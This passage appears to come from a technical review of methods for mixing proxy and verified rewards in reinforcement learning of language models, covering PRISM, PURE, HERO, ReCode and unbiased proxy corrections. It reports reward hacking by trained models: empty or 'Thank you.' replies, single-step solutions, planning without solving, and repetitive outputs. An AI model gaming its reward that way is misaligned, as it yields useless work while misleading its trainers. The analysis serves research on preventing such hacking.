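Even perfect normalisation leaves every reward pulling on the same policy. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, train a separate "positive" policy on each reward and one "negative" policy on answers that do badly on any of them. When the model writes, each policy gives every possible next token a score. The program adds the positive policies' scores, multiplied by their weights, and subtracts the negative policy's:

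combined score = α₁ · score₁ + α₂ · score₂ + … − γ · negative score

Here γ is the weight on the negative policy, not a discount factor. The designer can change the weights without retraining the model. In a tool-calling test, raising one policy's weight improved the quality that its reward measured.

On science questions, the method, called PRISM, scored 62.7 overall with a 1.5B DeepSeek model, compared with 45.0 for GDPO. Much of the improvement came from better answer formatting. On the harder of the two benchmarks, correct formatting rose from 26% to 81%, but accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. The gain reported for a Qwen model of the same size, from 63.3 to 71.3, seems to contain an arithmetic error, because the paper's component scores average about 65.9 rather than 71.3.

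A designer could train one policy on the true reward and another on the proxy, then set the proxy policy's weight to zero at deployment. Liang and colleagues didn't try this. In their test of different weights, every positive policy kept a weight of at least 0.25. Removing the proxy policy might not remove all of the proxy's bias. To save memory, all the policies share one language model and differ only in a short learned prefix. Training any positive policy changes the shared model, so what the model learns from the proxy can affect the policy trained on the true reward, as with the shared layers in SAC-X.

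## PURE and step scores with true rewards on a tenth of the problems

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained mathematics models with known answers for only a tenth of the problems, whereas the GDPO experiments used programs that could check every answer. Their method, PURE, gives each step of a solution a proxy score and adds a true reward when the problem has a known answer.

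In the mixed setting, Cheng and colleagues kept the answers to a random 800 of the roughly 8,000 training problems and used the rest without answers. The proxy was a process reward model, which reads a solution step by step and scores each step given the ones before it. They trained it on a dataset in which people had marked individual steps as right or wrong. The model was good for its time. When it picked the best of 1,024 solutions written by another language model, accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 62.6%, compared with 42.4% for a single solution.

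The policy writes eight solutions to each problem, and PURE adds two advantages, one from true rewards and one from step scores. The true part is a solution's reward, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the average reward of the other seven solutions. If two of the eight are correct, each correct one gets 1 − 1/7, or about +0.86, and each wrong one gets −2/7, or about −0.29. Open problems don't have this part. The process part comes from the step scores, minus a baseline computed from the other seven solutions. Unlike GRPO, PURE doesn't divide either part by a standard deviation, so it doesn't magnify small differences.

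### Summed scores and the worst step

Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. PURE credits it with the lowest score in the solution instead, and gives zero credit to steps after the worst one. Here is an invented solution with a mistake in step 5, before subtracting any baseline and with γ = 1:

| Step | Score | Summed credit | Worst-step credit |
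|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.9 |
| 2. Names a useful formula | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| 3. Plans the calculation | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| 4. Substitutes the numbers | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| 5. Makes an arithmetic mistake | −0.9 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| 6. States the wrong answer | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Training with summed credit makes the opening steps more likely, even though the solution is wrong, and makes the calculation less likely, so the model can learn to plan and never calculate. Training with worst-step credit makes everything up to the mistake less likely, much as a check of the final answer would.

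Summed scores also grow with the number of steps. Ten planning steps that score 0.8 each add up to 8, while a correct four-step solution that scores 0.9 on every step adds up to 3.6. Worst-step credit ranks the correct solution higher because its lowest score is 0.9, compared with 0.8 for the planning steps.

In practice PURE uses a smooth version of the minimum, which multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T). The rest of the training code can add up the weighted scores as usual. At the temperature used in the main experiments, T = 0.1, step 5 above gets about 99.8% of the weight.

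The minimum limits how much the policy can gain from high-scoring steps, but it doesn't correct the scores. It also creates an incentive to write fewer steps, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. For example, a one-line reply that scores 0.95 outscores any full solution whose weakest step scores less.

### Three reward settings

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models with step scores alone, with verified rewards alone, and with both. The verified-only runs used the answers to all 8,000 problems. These are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks, using worst-step credit:

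| Base model | Before training | Step scores only | Verified rewards only | Step scores and 800 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The paper reports an average of 49.3% for step scores alone on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the five results actually average 48.3%, the same as for verified rewards alone. However, runs that used step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to match the verified-only run's accuracy on MATH-500.

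The jump to 53.3% depends almost entirely on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%, or by nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, the three settings average 45.4%, 45.3% and 46.0%. The evidence from the 1.5B model is stronger, since its mixed run leads by about 2.5 points even without AMC23. For Qwen2.5-7B, the paper lists the same five benchmark scores for training on step scores alone as it does elsewhere for a 230-step run of the mixed setting, so one of the two may be mislabeled.

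Summed credit failed much more clearly. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B it collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the benchmark average had dropped to around 30%, well below the untrained model. This happened both with and without the 800 answers, so true rewards on a tenth of the problems weren't enough to make up for a badly designed proxy term.

Training with worst-step credit and no true rewards worked until about training step 270. Then the verified reward, which Cheng and colleagues recorded but didn't use in that run, fell sharply while the process reward rose. They saw this kind of reward hacking in every experiment that relied on step scores alone. The accuracy table doesn't show the drop because it reports the best checkpoint from each run.

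### Three kinds of hacking, and a collapse

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their models exploited the step scores:

- Some models planned without solving, as in the example above. Summed credit encouraged this.
- Some models wrote the whole solution as a single step. PURE splits solutions at blank lines, and an early baseline subtracted the average score per step once for every step. If that average was 0.1, a ten-step solution lost 1.0 and a two-step solution only 0.2, so the models stopped writing blank lines. A baseline computed over tokens removed this incentive.
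- Some models wrote nothing useful, such as "Thank you." or an empty reply. The process reward model reads from left to right and gives such a step a high score without knowing that no solution will follow.

The third kind ended the runs that used step scores alone. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) helps explain why one such error can matter so much. It shows that an output whose proxy score is below the policy's initial average generally doesn't gain probability. A process reward model can therefore underrate many mediocre solutions without much harm, but if it gives a worthless reply a very high score, training makes that reply more likely once the policy has sampled it.

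A different failure occurred in a mixed run on Qwen2.5-7B with the process scores doubled. At step 361, the model began to produce long, highly repetitive solutions that the verifier accepted as correct, and by step 365 training had collapsed. The paper calls these solutions "pseudo-positive" but doesn't show that their final answers were wrong. The verifier checked only the final answers, so it may have accepted repetitive solutions whose answers were correct.

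The timing suggests that these solutions caused the collapse, as Cheng and colleagues conclude. But giving such solutions a reward of 0 instead of 1 didn't help much. They attribute this to the model switching to repeating itself in near-synonyms, which their repetition detector missed. The doubled process scores may also have contributed. Either way, part of the fault lay in the true reward, and a better proxy correction would not have removed that part.

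### Why might a tenth have been enough?

Mixed runs with worst-step credit trained stably, while runs on step scores alone ended in hacking. The experiments don't isolate the reason. No run used the 800 answered problems without step scores, so the results can't show how much the 7,200 open problems added. Cheng and colleagues also used half the learning rate in the runs on step scores alone. This complicates the accuracy comparison, but it probably doesn't explain the mixed runs' stability, because a lower learning rate would normally delay hacking.

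The obvious explanation is that the true rewards made hacking unprofitable. The policy can't tell which problems have answers, so a habit of replying "Thank you." would cost it reward on the verified tenth. But the average effect is small. Suppose the reply has a process score of 0.95, and a correct solution has a weakest step of 0.70:

| Answer | Process score | With a true reward added on a tenth | True reward |
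|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank you." | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Correct solution | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1 |

The empty reply still scores highest, because PURE maximises J_proxy + 0.1 · J_true on average across all the problems. True rewards on a tenth of the problems reverse the ranking only when the empty reply's lead in process score is less than 0.1.

So either the real gap was small, or the true rewards helped in some other way. They may have kept the policy writing full solutions, so that it rarely sampled an empty reply and had little chance to learn from one. They may also have only delayed the hacking, and the runs on the two mathematics models, which lasted 500 steps, may have been too short to show it. Longer runs with several label rates would help distinguish these explanations.

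Later work supports the finding that a few verified problems can help a lot. *TraPO* (2025) uses answered problems to guide learning on unanswered ones, and reports results close to full supervision with 10% of the labels. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports beating fully supervised models with the same share. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026), verified rewards stabilised a judge model's score, which helped the student model on related tasks.

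Step scores in particular call for some caution. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that process reward models are often better for choosing among finished solutions, but that rewards for whole answers can beat them in online training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a small labelled set to calibrate a judge's probabilities before training on them. It also includes two useful controls that PURE lacks: a random reward and a comparison with equal numbers of labels.

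### Correcting the proxy instead of adding to it

Designers can use the same random labels to cancel the proxy's errors on average. Let P be an answer's proxy score, R its true reward, and q the probability that it gets a true label. Let Z be 1 if it gets one and 0 if it doesn't. The corrected reward is

R̂ = P + (Z / q) · (R − P)

An unlabelled answer keeps its proxy score. A labelled one also gets the true-minus-proxy difference, divided by the labelling rate.

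R̂ is an unbiased estimate of R, however bad the proxy is. For a given answer, R and P are fixed and only Z is random. Z averages q, so Z / q averages 1 and R̂ averages P + (R − P) = R. A policy-gradient update multiplies the reward by ∇ log π, which doesn't depend on Z, so the average update is also the same as with full labelling.

With q = 0.1, the reply "Thank you." gets 0.95 nine times out of ten. The tenth time it gets 0.95 + 10 × (0 − 0.95) = −8.55, so it averages 0. The correct solution gets 0.70 or 3.70 and averages 1. The correct solution now ranks higher on average, even though the process reward model still makes the same errors.

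The cost is noise. For one answer, the variance of R̂ is (R − P)² times the variance of Z / q, which is (1 − q) / q. Over all answers,

Var(R̂) = Var(R) + average of (R − P)² × (1 − q) / q

Suppose half the answers are correct, so that Var(R) = 0.25, and the proxy's typical error is 0.3, so that the average squared error is 0.09. To estimate the average true reward as precisely as full labelling does, the designers need:

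| Share labelled | Variance of R̂ | Answers needed, relative to full labelling | True labels needed, relative to full labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 1.4 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 4.2 | 0.42 |
| 1% | 9.16 | 37 | 0.37 |

Making labels rarer requires many more answers, and the saving in labels soon levels off. In this example, the number of labels can never fall below 36% of the original (0.09 / 0.25). If the proxy's average squared error were above 0.25, the designers would do better to replace the proxy with a constant guess of 0.5.

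The guarantee also requires a known labelling probability that doesn't depend on the proxy's hidden errors, so labelling only the easy problems would break it. GRPO's division by a standard deviation breaks it too if done after the correction, because that division isn't linear. PURE chose its 800 labelled problems only once, and a 500-step run with 64 problems per step goes through all 8,000 about four times. The policy could therefore learn those 800 particularly well, and the corrections would then no longer represent the other 7,200.

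Even when the correction works, it only replaces missing labels. If the policy never finds a correct answer, the corrected reward averages zero for everything it tries, so the correction removes the proxy's guidance as well as its bias.

### The correction in policy training

The idea comes from statistics. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) combines a small labelled dataset with many machine predictions. It multiplies the prediction by an adjustable weight wherever the prediction appears, so the estimate stays unbiased and can rely less on poor predictions.

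Researchers have since used the correction in training. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) combines a few attempts in an accurate environment with many in a less accurate one that is easier to run. Its policy gradient estimate is unbiased for the accurate environment and, with the best weight, has lower variance whenever results from the two environments are correlated. *DeDPO* (2026) applies the correction when training image-generating diffusion models on preferences, some of which come from another model.

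The test closest to PURE's problem is in *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on school mathematics, using a verifier on 5%, 10% or 30% of problems and a noisy reward model on the rest. They computed the true and proxy advantages separately before combining their updates, to keep GRPO's normalisation from interfering with the correction.

Frankel and colleagues also prove that with n true labels, the variance of the unbiased update can't fall below S/n, however many proxy scores the designers add. S is the part of the true update's variance that the proxy can't predict. If the correlation between the two updates is 0.7, S is about half of the original variance, so the proxy helps about as much as doubling the number of labels. They also cite a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges,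 no unbiased correction can cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

*ABC-Align* therefore lets some bias back in. It multiplies the correction for the proxy's error by a number a, which leaves a fraction 1 − a of the bias in the update. With plenty of proxy scores, the best value is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the proxy's bias. If B² equals S/n, then a = 0.5 and half the bias remains. With ten times as many labels, a rises to 0.91. The program estimates these quantities again at every step by comparing two halves of the labelled batch.

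This method reached 72.1% accuracy with 5% of the labels and 75.2% with 30%. The unbiased correction scored 1.5 to 2 points lower, but it still beat both training on the labelled problems alone and pooling the two kinds of reward. This is fairly good evidence that correcting a proxy works better than mixing it with the true rewards.

It is weaker evidence about reward hacking, because the reward model's noise level was fixed. The proxy's bias can grow suddenly when a policy discovers that the proxy rewards an empty reply, and a batch with only a few labelled problems gives a poor estimate of that bias. The controller might not respond in time, given that one PURE run collapsed within five updates.

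Other corrections use the verifier's average error rates instead of true labels on a random sample. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates how often a verifier accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, then adjusts its rewards to compensate. This produced gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, the adjusted reward is about 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one, so right answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0.

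But if the verifier always accepts "Thank you.", that reply always earns 1.29. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that a similar correction failed when wrong labels followed the model's errors, even with the true error rates supplied. True labels on randomly chosen problems avoid that assumption because they measure the proxy's error on the answers the policy is currently writing.

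## HERO and reward-model scores confined by a verifier

PURE adds its step scores to the verified reward, so an empty reply with a high enough score can still outrank a correct solution. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) prevented this with HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization). A verifier sorts the answers to each prompt into right and wrong. A reward model scores every answer, and HERO rescales these scores into a narrow band for the right answers and a lower one for the wrong answers. The reward model can therefore rank answers within each group but can't rank a wrong answer above a right one.

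### Strict checkers and a lenient reward model

HERO uses a reward model because verifiers make mistakes too. To measure these mistakes, Tao and colleagues collected 750 answers from three language models to 250 mathematics problems. Half of the problems have answers in complicated formats, and a small model almost never solved the other half.

| Checker | Correct answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts that were right |
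|---|---|---|---|
| A strict rule, math_reward | 10.1% | 0.3% | 53.6% |
| The Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 67.6% |
| math_verify, from the training framework verl | 68.4% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| AceMath-7B reward model, accepting scores of 1 or more | 91.7% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| The same model, accepting scores of 7 or more | 62.4% | 18.1% | 71.9% |

The rejected answers are often correct in substance. In examples from Tao and colleagues, one checker rejected "f(x) = 2x" because the model had put it in a box, and another rejected two correct lists given in the opposite order.

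Comparing 10.1% with 91.7% overstates the case for a reward model, because the comparison uses the worst of the three rules. The verl checker accepted no wrong answers and judged more answers correctly than the reward model did at any cut-off tested. According to the results tables, training used this checker, but the appendix names the library, which has much lower recall.

### Two bands and a weight for each prompt

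For each answer, let x be its position within its own class:

x = (score − lowest score in the class) / (highest − lowest score in the class)

The formula also has a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The reward is then

- −α + 2αx for a wrong answer, which lies between −α and α
- 1 − β + 2βx for a right answer, which lies between 1 − β and 1 + β.

The bands stay apart if α + β < 1. The paper allows each to be as large as 1, which can break this condition. With α = β = 0.6, for example, a wrong answer could get 0.6 and a right one 0.4. In the experiments both were 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2, so the bands stayed well apart.

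Here is an invented group of four answers with α = β = 0.05:

| Answer | Verdict | Reward-model score | HERO reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 6 | 1.05 |
| B | right | 2 | 0.95 |
| C | wrong | 7 | 0.05 |
| D | wrong | 1 | −0.05 |

The reward model alone would put C first. HERO puts it third.

The rescaling fills the whole band however close the scores are, so A and B would get the same rewards if they had scored 6.01 and 6.00. To reduce the influence of such prompts, HERO multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by

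w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + exp(−k(σ − σ̄)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward-model scores for that prompt and σ̄ is its running average. With w_min = 0.5, w_max = 2 and k = 5, a prompt with an average spread gets a weight of 1.25. The weight falls to 0.61 if the spread is half a point below average and rises to 1.89 if it is half a point above. (The appendix gives different settings: 0.4, 3 and 6.) Every answer to a prompt gets the same positive weight, so the order of the answers doesn't change.

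### Results on Qwen3-4B-Base

Tao and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 2,000 of its own correct answers. They then trained it with GRPO on 2,000 problems, sampling eight answers to each. In the results below, each easy-to-verify score is an average over four benchmarks, and each hard-to-verify score is an average over two benchmarks on which GPT-4o compared the model's answers with reference answers.

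| Training problems | Tests | Verifier only | Reward model only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Easy | 58.3% | 56.4% | 62.0% |
| Easy to verify | Hard | 57.1% | 54.6% | 66.3% |
| Hard to verify | Easy | 47.4% | 55.1% | 56.8% |
| Hard to verify | Hard | 54.2% | 53.7% | 56.5% |
| Half of each | Easy | 56.1% | 55.1% | 58.8% |
| Half of each | Hard | 58.9% | 54.0% | 64.1% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2% on the easy tests and 47.1% on the hard ones. HERO has the highest average in every row, and its lead of about nine points in the second row is too large for the choice of test questions to explain.

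HERO's lead is much smaller after training on hard-to-verify problems, where a designer would most want help. The label "hard-to-verify" may also be inaccurate, because the set consists of problems for which a generated solution failed the verifier's check. A solution can fail because the verifier is too strict or because the solution itself is wrong.

With a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B, trained on easy-to-verify problems, HERO averaged 32.6% on the two hard tests, compared with 30.3% for the verifier alone. But on one of those tests, HardVerify-Math, HERO scored lowest, with 28.4% against 31.6% for the verifier and 29.6% for the reward model.

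A more lenient checker might account for part of HERO's gain. When Tao and colleagues replaced the rule with another language model that judged answers right or wrong, the hard-test average in the second row rose from 57.1% to 62.5%, more than half the way to HERO's 66.3%. On the easy tests, however, HERO did better than the rule but the lenient judge did not.

### A plain sum, and scores for only one class

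Several smaller tests, all using easy-to-verify training data, help explain the result. Their only results on hard problems are from HardVerify-Math, where HERO scored 73.2%, so that score isn't comparable with the 66.3% average.

| Reward | Easy tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Plain sum, verifier's weight 0.1 | 57.6% | 60.2% |
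| Plain sum, verifier's weight 0.5 | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Plain sum, verifier's weight 0.9 | 55.9% | 60.4% |
| HERO with no band for either class | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| HERO with a band for right answers only | 60.3% | 65.2% |
| HERO with a band for wrong answers only | 61.4% | 68.4% |
| Full HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% |

None of the plain sums clearly beat the verifier alone. Oddly, the sum that gave the verifier the most weight did worst on the easy tests. This may be because the sum used the reward model's raw scores, in which case a wrong answer scored 9 points higher would tie with a correct one, even with weights of 0.9 for the verifier and 0.1 for the reward model. It may also be noise, since test scores vary by a couple of points from run to run. Either way, HERO's lead over the best sum is good evidence that the way of combining the two signals matters. The prompt weights can't explain the whole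 lead, because HERO still scored 60.8% and 69.4% without them.

Ranking the wrong answers helped more than ranking the right ones. This fits the usual difficulty with sparse rewards, since a model that keeps failing has the most to gain from learning which failures were better. Much of HERO's benefit therefore comes from the answers where the verifier offers the least protection.

The width of the bands mattered less clearly:

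| α and β | Easy-to-verify training: easy tests, HardVerify-Math | Mixed training: easy tests, HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 62.0%, 73.2% | 56.4%, 68.8% |
| 0.1 | 60.3%, 69.8% | 58.8%, 71.4% |
| 0.2 | 59.4%, 68.6% | 58.1%, 69.6% |

Tao and colleagues conclude that narrow bands suit problems with a reliable verifier and wider bands suit mixed problems. That is plausible, but HardVerify-Math has only 250 problems, so each of its scores has a standard error of about three points. Using a reward model with 72 billion parameters instead of 7 billion also made little difference (62.8% and 71.4%).

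### Whether GRPO cancels the narrow band

A narrow band is supposed to keep the proxy's influence small, but dividing by a group's standard deviation can undo this, as the arithmetic of group normalisation showed. HERO's published settings don't specify whether this division was on. It probably was, because Tao and colleagues trained with GRPO in verl, where ordinary GRPO appears to keep the division. Users turn it off to get a variant called Dr. GRPO, according to verl's documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*.

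The table shows how that would affect the gap in advantage between the best and the worst wrong answer. The mixed group is the one above, and the other group has four wrong answers with scores of 7, 5, 3 and 1.

| α and β | Mixed group, no division | Mixed group, division | All wrong, no division | All wrong, division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 2.68 |

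If GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, it undoes HERO's rescaling when every answer in the group is wrong. The width of the band then has no effect, and the advantages are the same as those from training on the reward model alone.

The division would also cancel the prompt weight w, since w multiplies every reward in the group. Yet the reported gain from the weights is 1.2 points on the easy tests and 3.8 on HardVerify-Math. If the experiments used the division and multiplied the rewards by the weights, as in the formula, this gain must be noise, and most of the differences between band widths could be noise too. If the gain is real, the experiments either skipped the division or applied the weights after it. This step is called "advantage reweighting" in the paper, which suggests that the weights were applied after the division.

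The evidence is mixed on how dangerous the division is. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, removing only the division brought collapsing agents back to the level of agents without a shaping reward. Skipping the groups in which every attempt failed recovered only part of the loss. The paper argues that a dense signal is dangerous as long as it varies within groups that it dominates. HERO's rescaling maintains this variation by stretching even tiny differences across the whole band. But the agents in that paper normalised over up to 200 separate steps, which allows advantages as large as 14, while an advantage in a group of eight answers can't exceed about 2.6.

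*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) is more reassuring. It trains language models to recommend items, and one version of its reward is the share of people who named an item. Suppose one list in a group contains an item that one person in 40 named, and the other lists contain nothing useful. The division then gives that list the same advantage as if all 40 people had named the item. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. A run on a different model, with an added control on length, trained normally, and the paper describes the amplification as a worst case rather than the typical outcome.

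### When the verifier rejects every answer

If the verifier accepts 30% of the answers to every prompt, about 6% of groups of eight contain no accepted answer. If it accepts 5%, about 66% of groups contain none. In these groups only the reward model ranks the answers, and it has performed poorly without a gate. When Tao and colleagues trained on its scores alone with hard-to-verify problems, the average score rose from below 5 to above 30 in 100 steps, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and near zero by step 150. The reward-model results in the table above must come from before this collapse or from other runs, since the model trained this way scored 79.6% on MATH-500. With easy-to-verify problems, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

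HERO's protection therefore has to come from the other prompts. If the model learns to produce nonsense that the reward model scores highly, the nonsense still gets a low reward wherever the verifier accepts at least one other answer. This protection is indirect, like that from PURE's 800 answered problems, and it weakens as accepted answers become rarer. HERO's published training curve covers 300 steps on easy-to-verify problems, where accuracy held steady at around 85%. A similar curve for hard-to-verify problems would be a better test.

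The prompt weights could make this problem worse. If one nonsensical answer scores 30 and the others score about 5, the scores vary so much that the prompt gets nearly the maximum weight.

Tao and colleagues checked how well the reward model separated right answers from wrong ones at one point in training. On the median prompt, a right answer had a 92% chance of outscoring a wrong one, although on about 14% of prompts the ranking was close to random. But HERO already uses the verifier to rank right answers above wrong ones. It relies on the reward model to rank the wrong answers sensibly against each other, and this check didn't measure that.

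The verifier can also introduce bias. Suppose answer C in the example is correct but the verifier rejects it because of its unusual format. HERO gives it 0.05, and with the division its advantage is about −0.90, so training makes it less likely even though the reward model rated it highest. The reward model's high score can make C more likely only when the verifier rejects the whole group. The division then helps by turning C's small bonus into a large advantage. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that an unreliable verifier biases the two classes, and that the model being trained may still exploit the reward model's remaining errors.

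### Paying for good reasoning only when the code works

Other designers give the proxy no say over wrong answers. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, trained a model to write programs, with a reward model that scores the reasoning before the code from 0 to 1. (An earlier version of the work called the gate Posterior-GRPO.) The total reward is

R = R_format + R_tests + R_reasoning, with the last term only if the code passes every test

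R_format and R_tests are each 0 or 1. A well-formatted program gets a total reward of 1 if it fails the tests, regardless of its reasoning, and between 2 and 3 if it passes. GDPO's conditioned length reward works the same way.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 50.4% on a set of coding benchmarks before training, 54.9% after training with test and format rewards alone, and 58.5% when the gated reasoning score was added. The reasoning score was a weak proxy. On 219 hand-checked pairs of good and flawed reasoning, it rated the good one higher only 62.6% of the time.

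Fan and colleagues also tried adding the reasoning score to every program's reward. The average reasoning score then rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps, while performance on coding problems stagnated. A softer gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, did better than the plain sum but worse than the strict gate.

The plain sum failed even though it never scored a failing program above a passing one with the same format. At worst, the two tied at 2 points each. Reward hacking can therefore occur even when wrong answers never outscore right ones. If most programs fail, the policy can gain more reward by improving the reasoning score of its failures than by learning to pass the tests.

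This seems to conflict with HERO, where scores for wrong answers were more useful than scores for right ones. The size of the reward may explain the difference. Good reasoning in a failed program could earn as much as passing every test, while HERO's rewards for the best and worst wrong answers differ by only 0.1. But if HERO's training included the division, that explanation fails for groups with no right answer, and the difference may come from the tasks or the reward models instead.

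Even with a strict gate, the proxy alone determines which programs are favored when every program in a group passes. Fan and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the group would otherwise provide no training signal. The proxy can also do less harm in this case, because it only ranks programs that work.

### Paying for the answer only when every step is right

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) reversed the gate by giving a correct final answer a reward of 1 only if every step leading to it is also correct, and 0 otherwise. They wanted to stop models from reaching right answers by invalid shortcuts.

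They compared this with weighted sums of the answer reward and the share of correct steps. The models had only 100 million parameters, and the problems were synthetic arithmetic stories with 11 to 14 operations in training and 15 to 20 in testing. Adding the step check raised the success rate on a single attempt by 4–5% compared with rewarding the answer alone. The best weighted sum put 0.2 on the answer and 0.8 on the steps, and the strict gate outperformed it.

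This supports learned step scores less than it may appear to. The researchers generated each problem from a known graph of calculations, so a program could check the steps exactly, and the step reward had few errors for the models to exploit. They also counted a test solution as correct only if its steps were right, so the strict gate trained the models on the same measure used to evaluate them.

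The strict gate also makes the reward sparser, because one wrong step is enough to lose it.

### Step scores that only divide the credit

*Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) ranks program repair attempts without using the proxy. Each attempt gets a reward of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the code compiles and whether the repair has the same meaning as a known correct one. GRPO computes the advantage from this reward alone. For attempts that compile, a judge model then scores each step, and these scores determine how much of the attempt's update each step receives.

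GRPO's normalisation can't enlarge the step scores because they never enter it. The scores also can't turn a bad attempt into a good one, although a mistaken score can still credit the wrong step for a successful repair. The compiler is a fairly weak gate, since deleting the faulty line may be enough to make a program compile. The main reward limits the damage by giving such shortcuts at most half credit.
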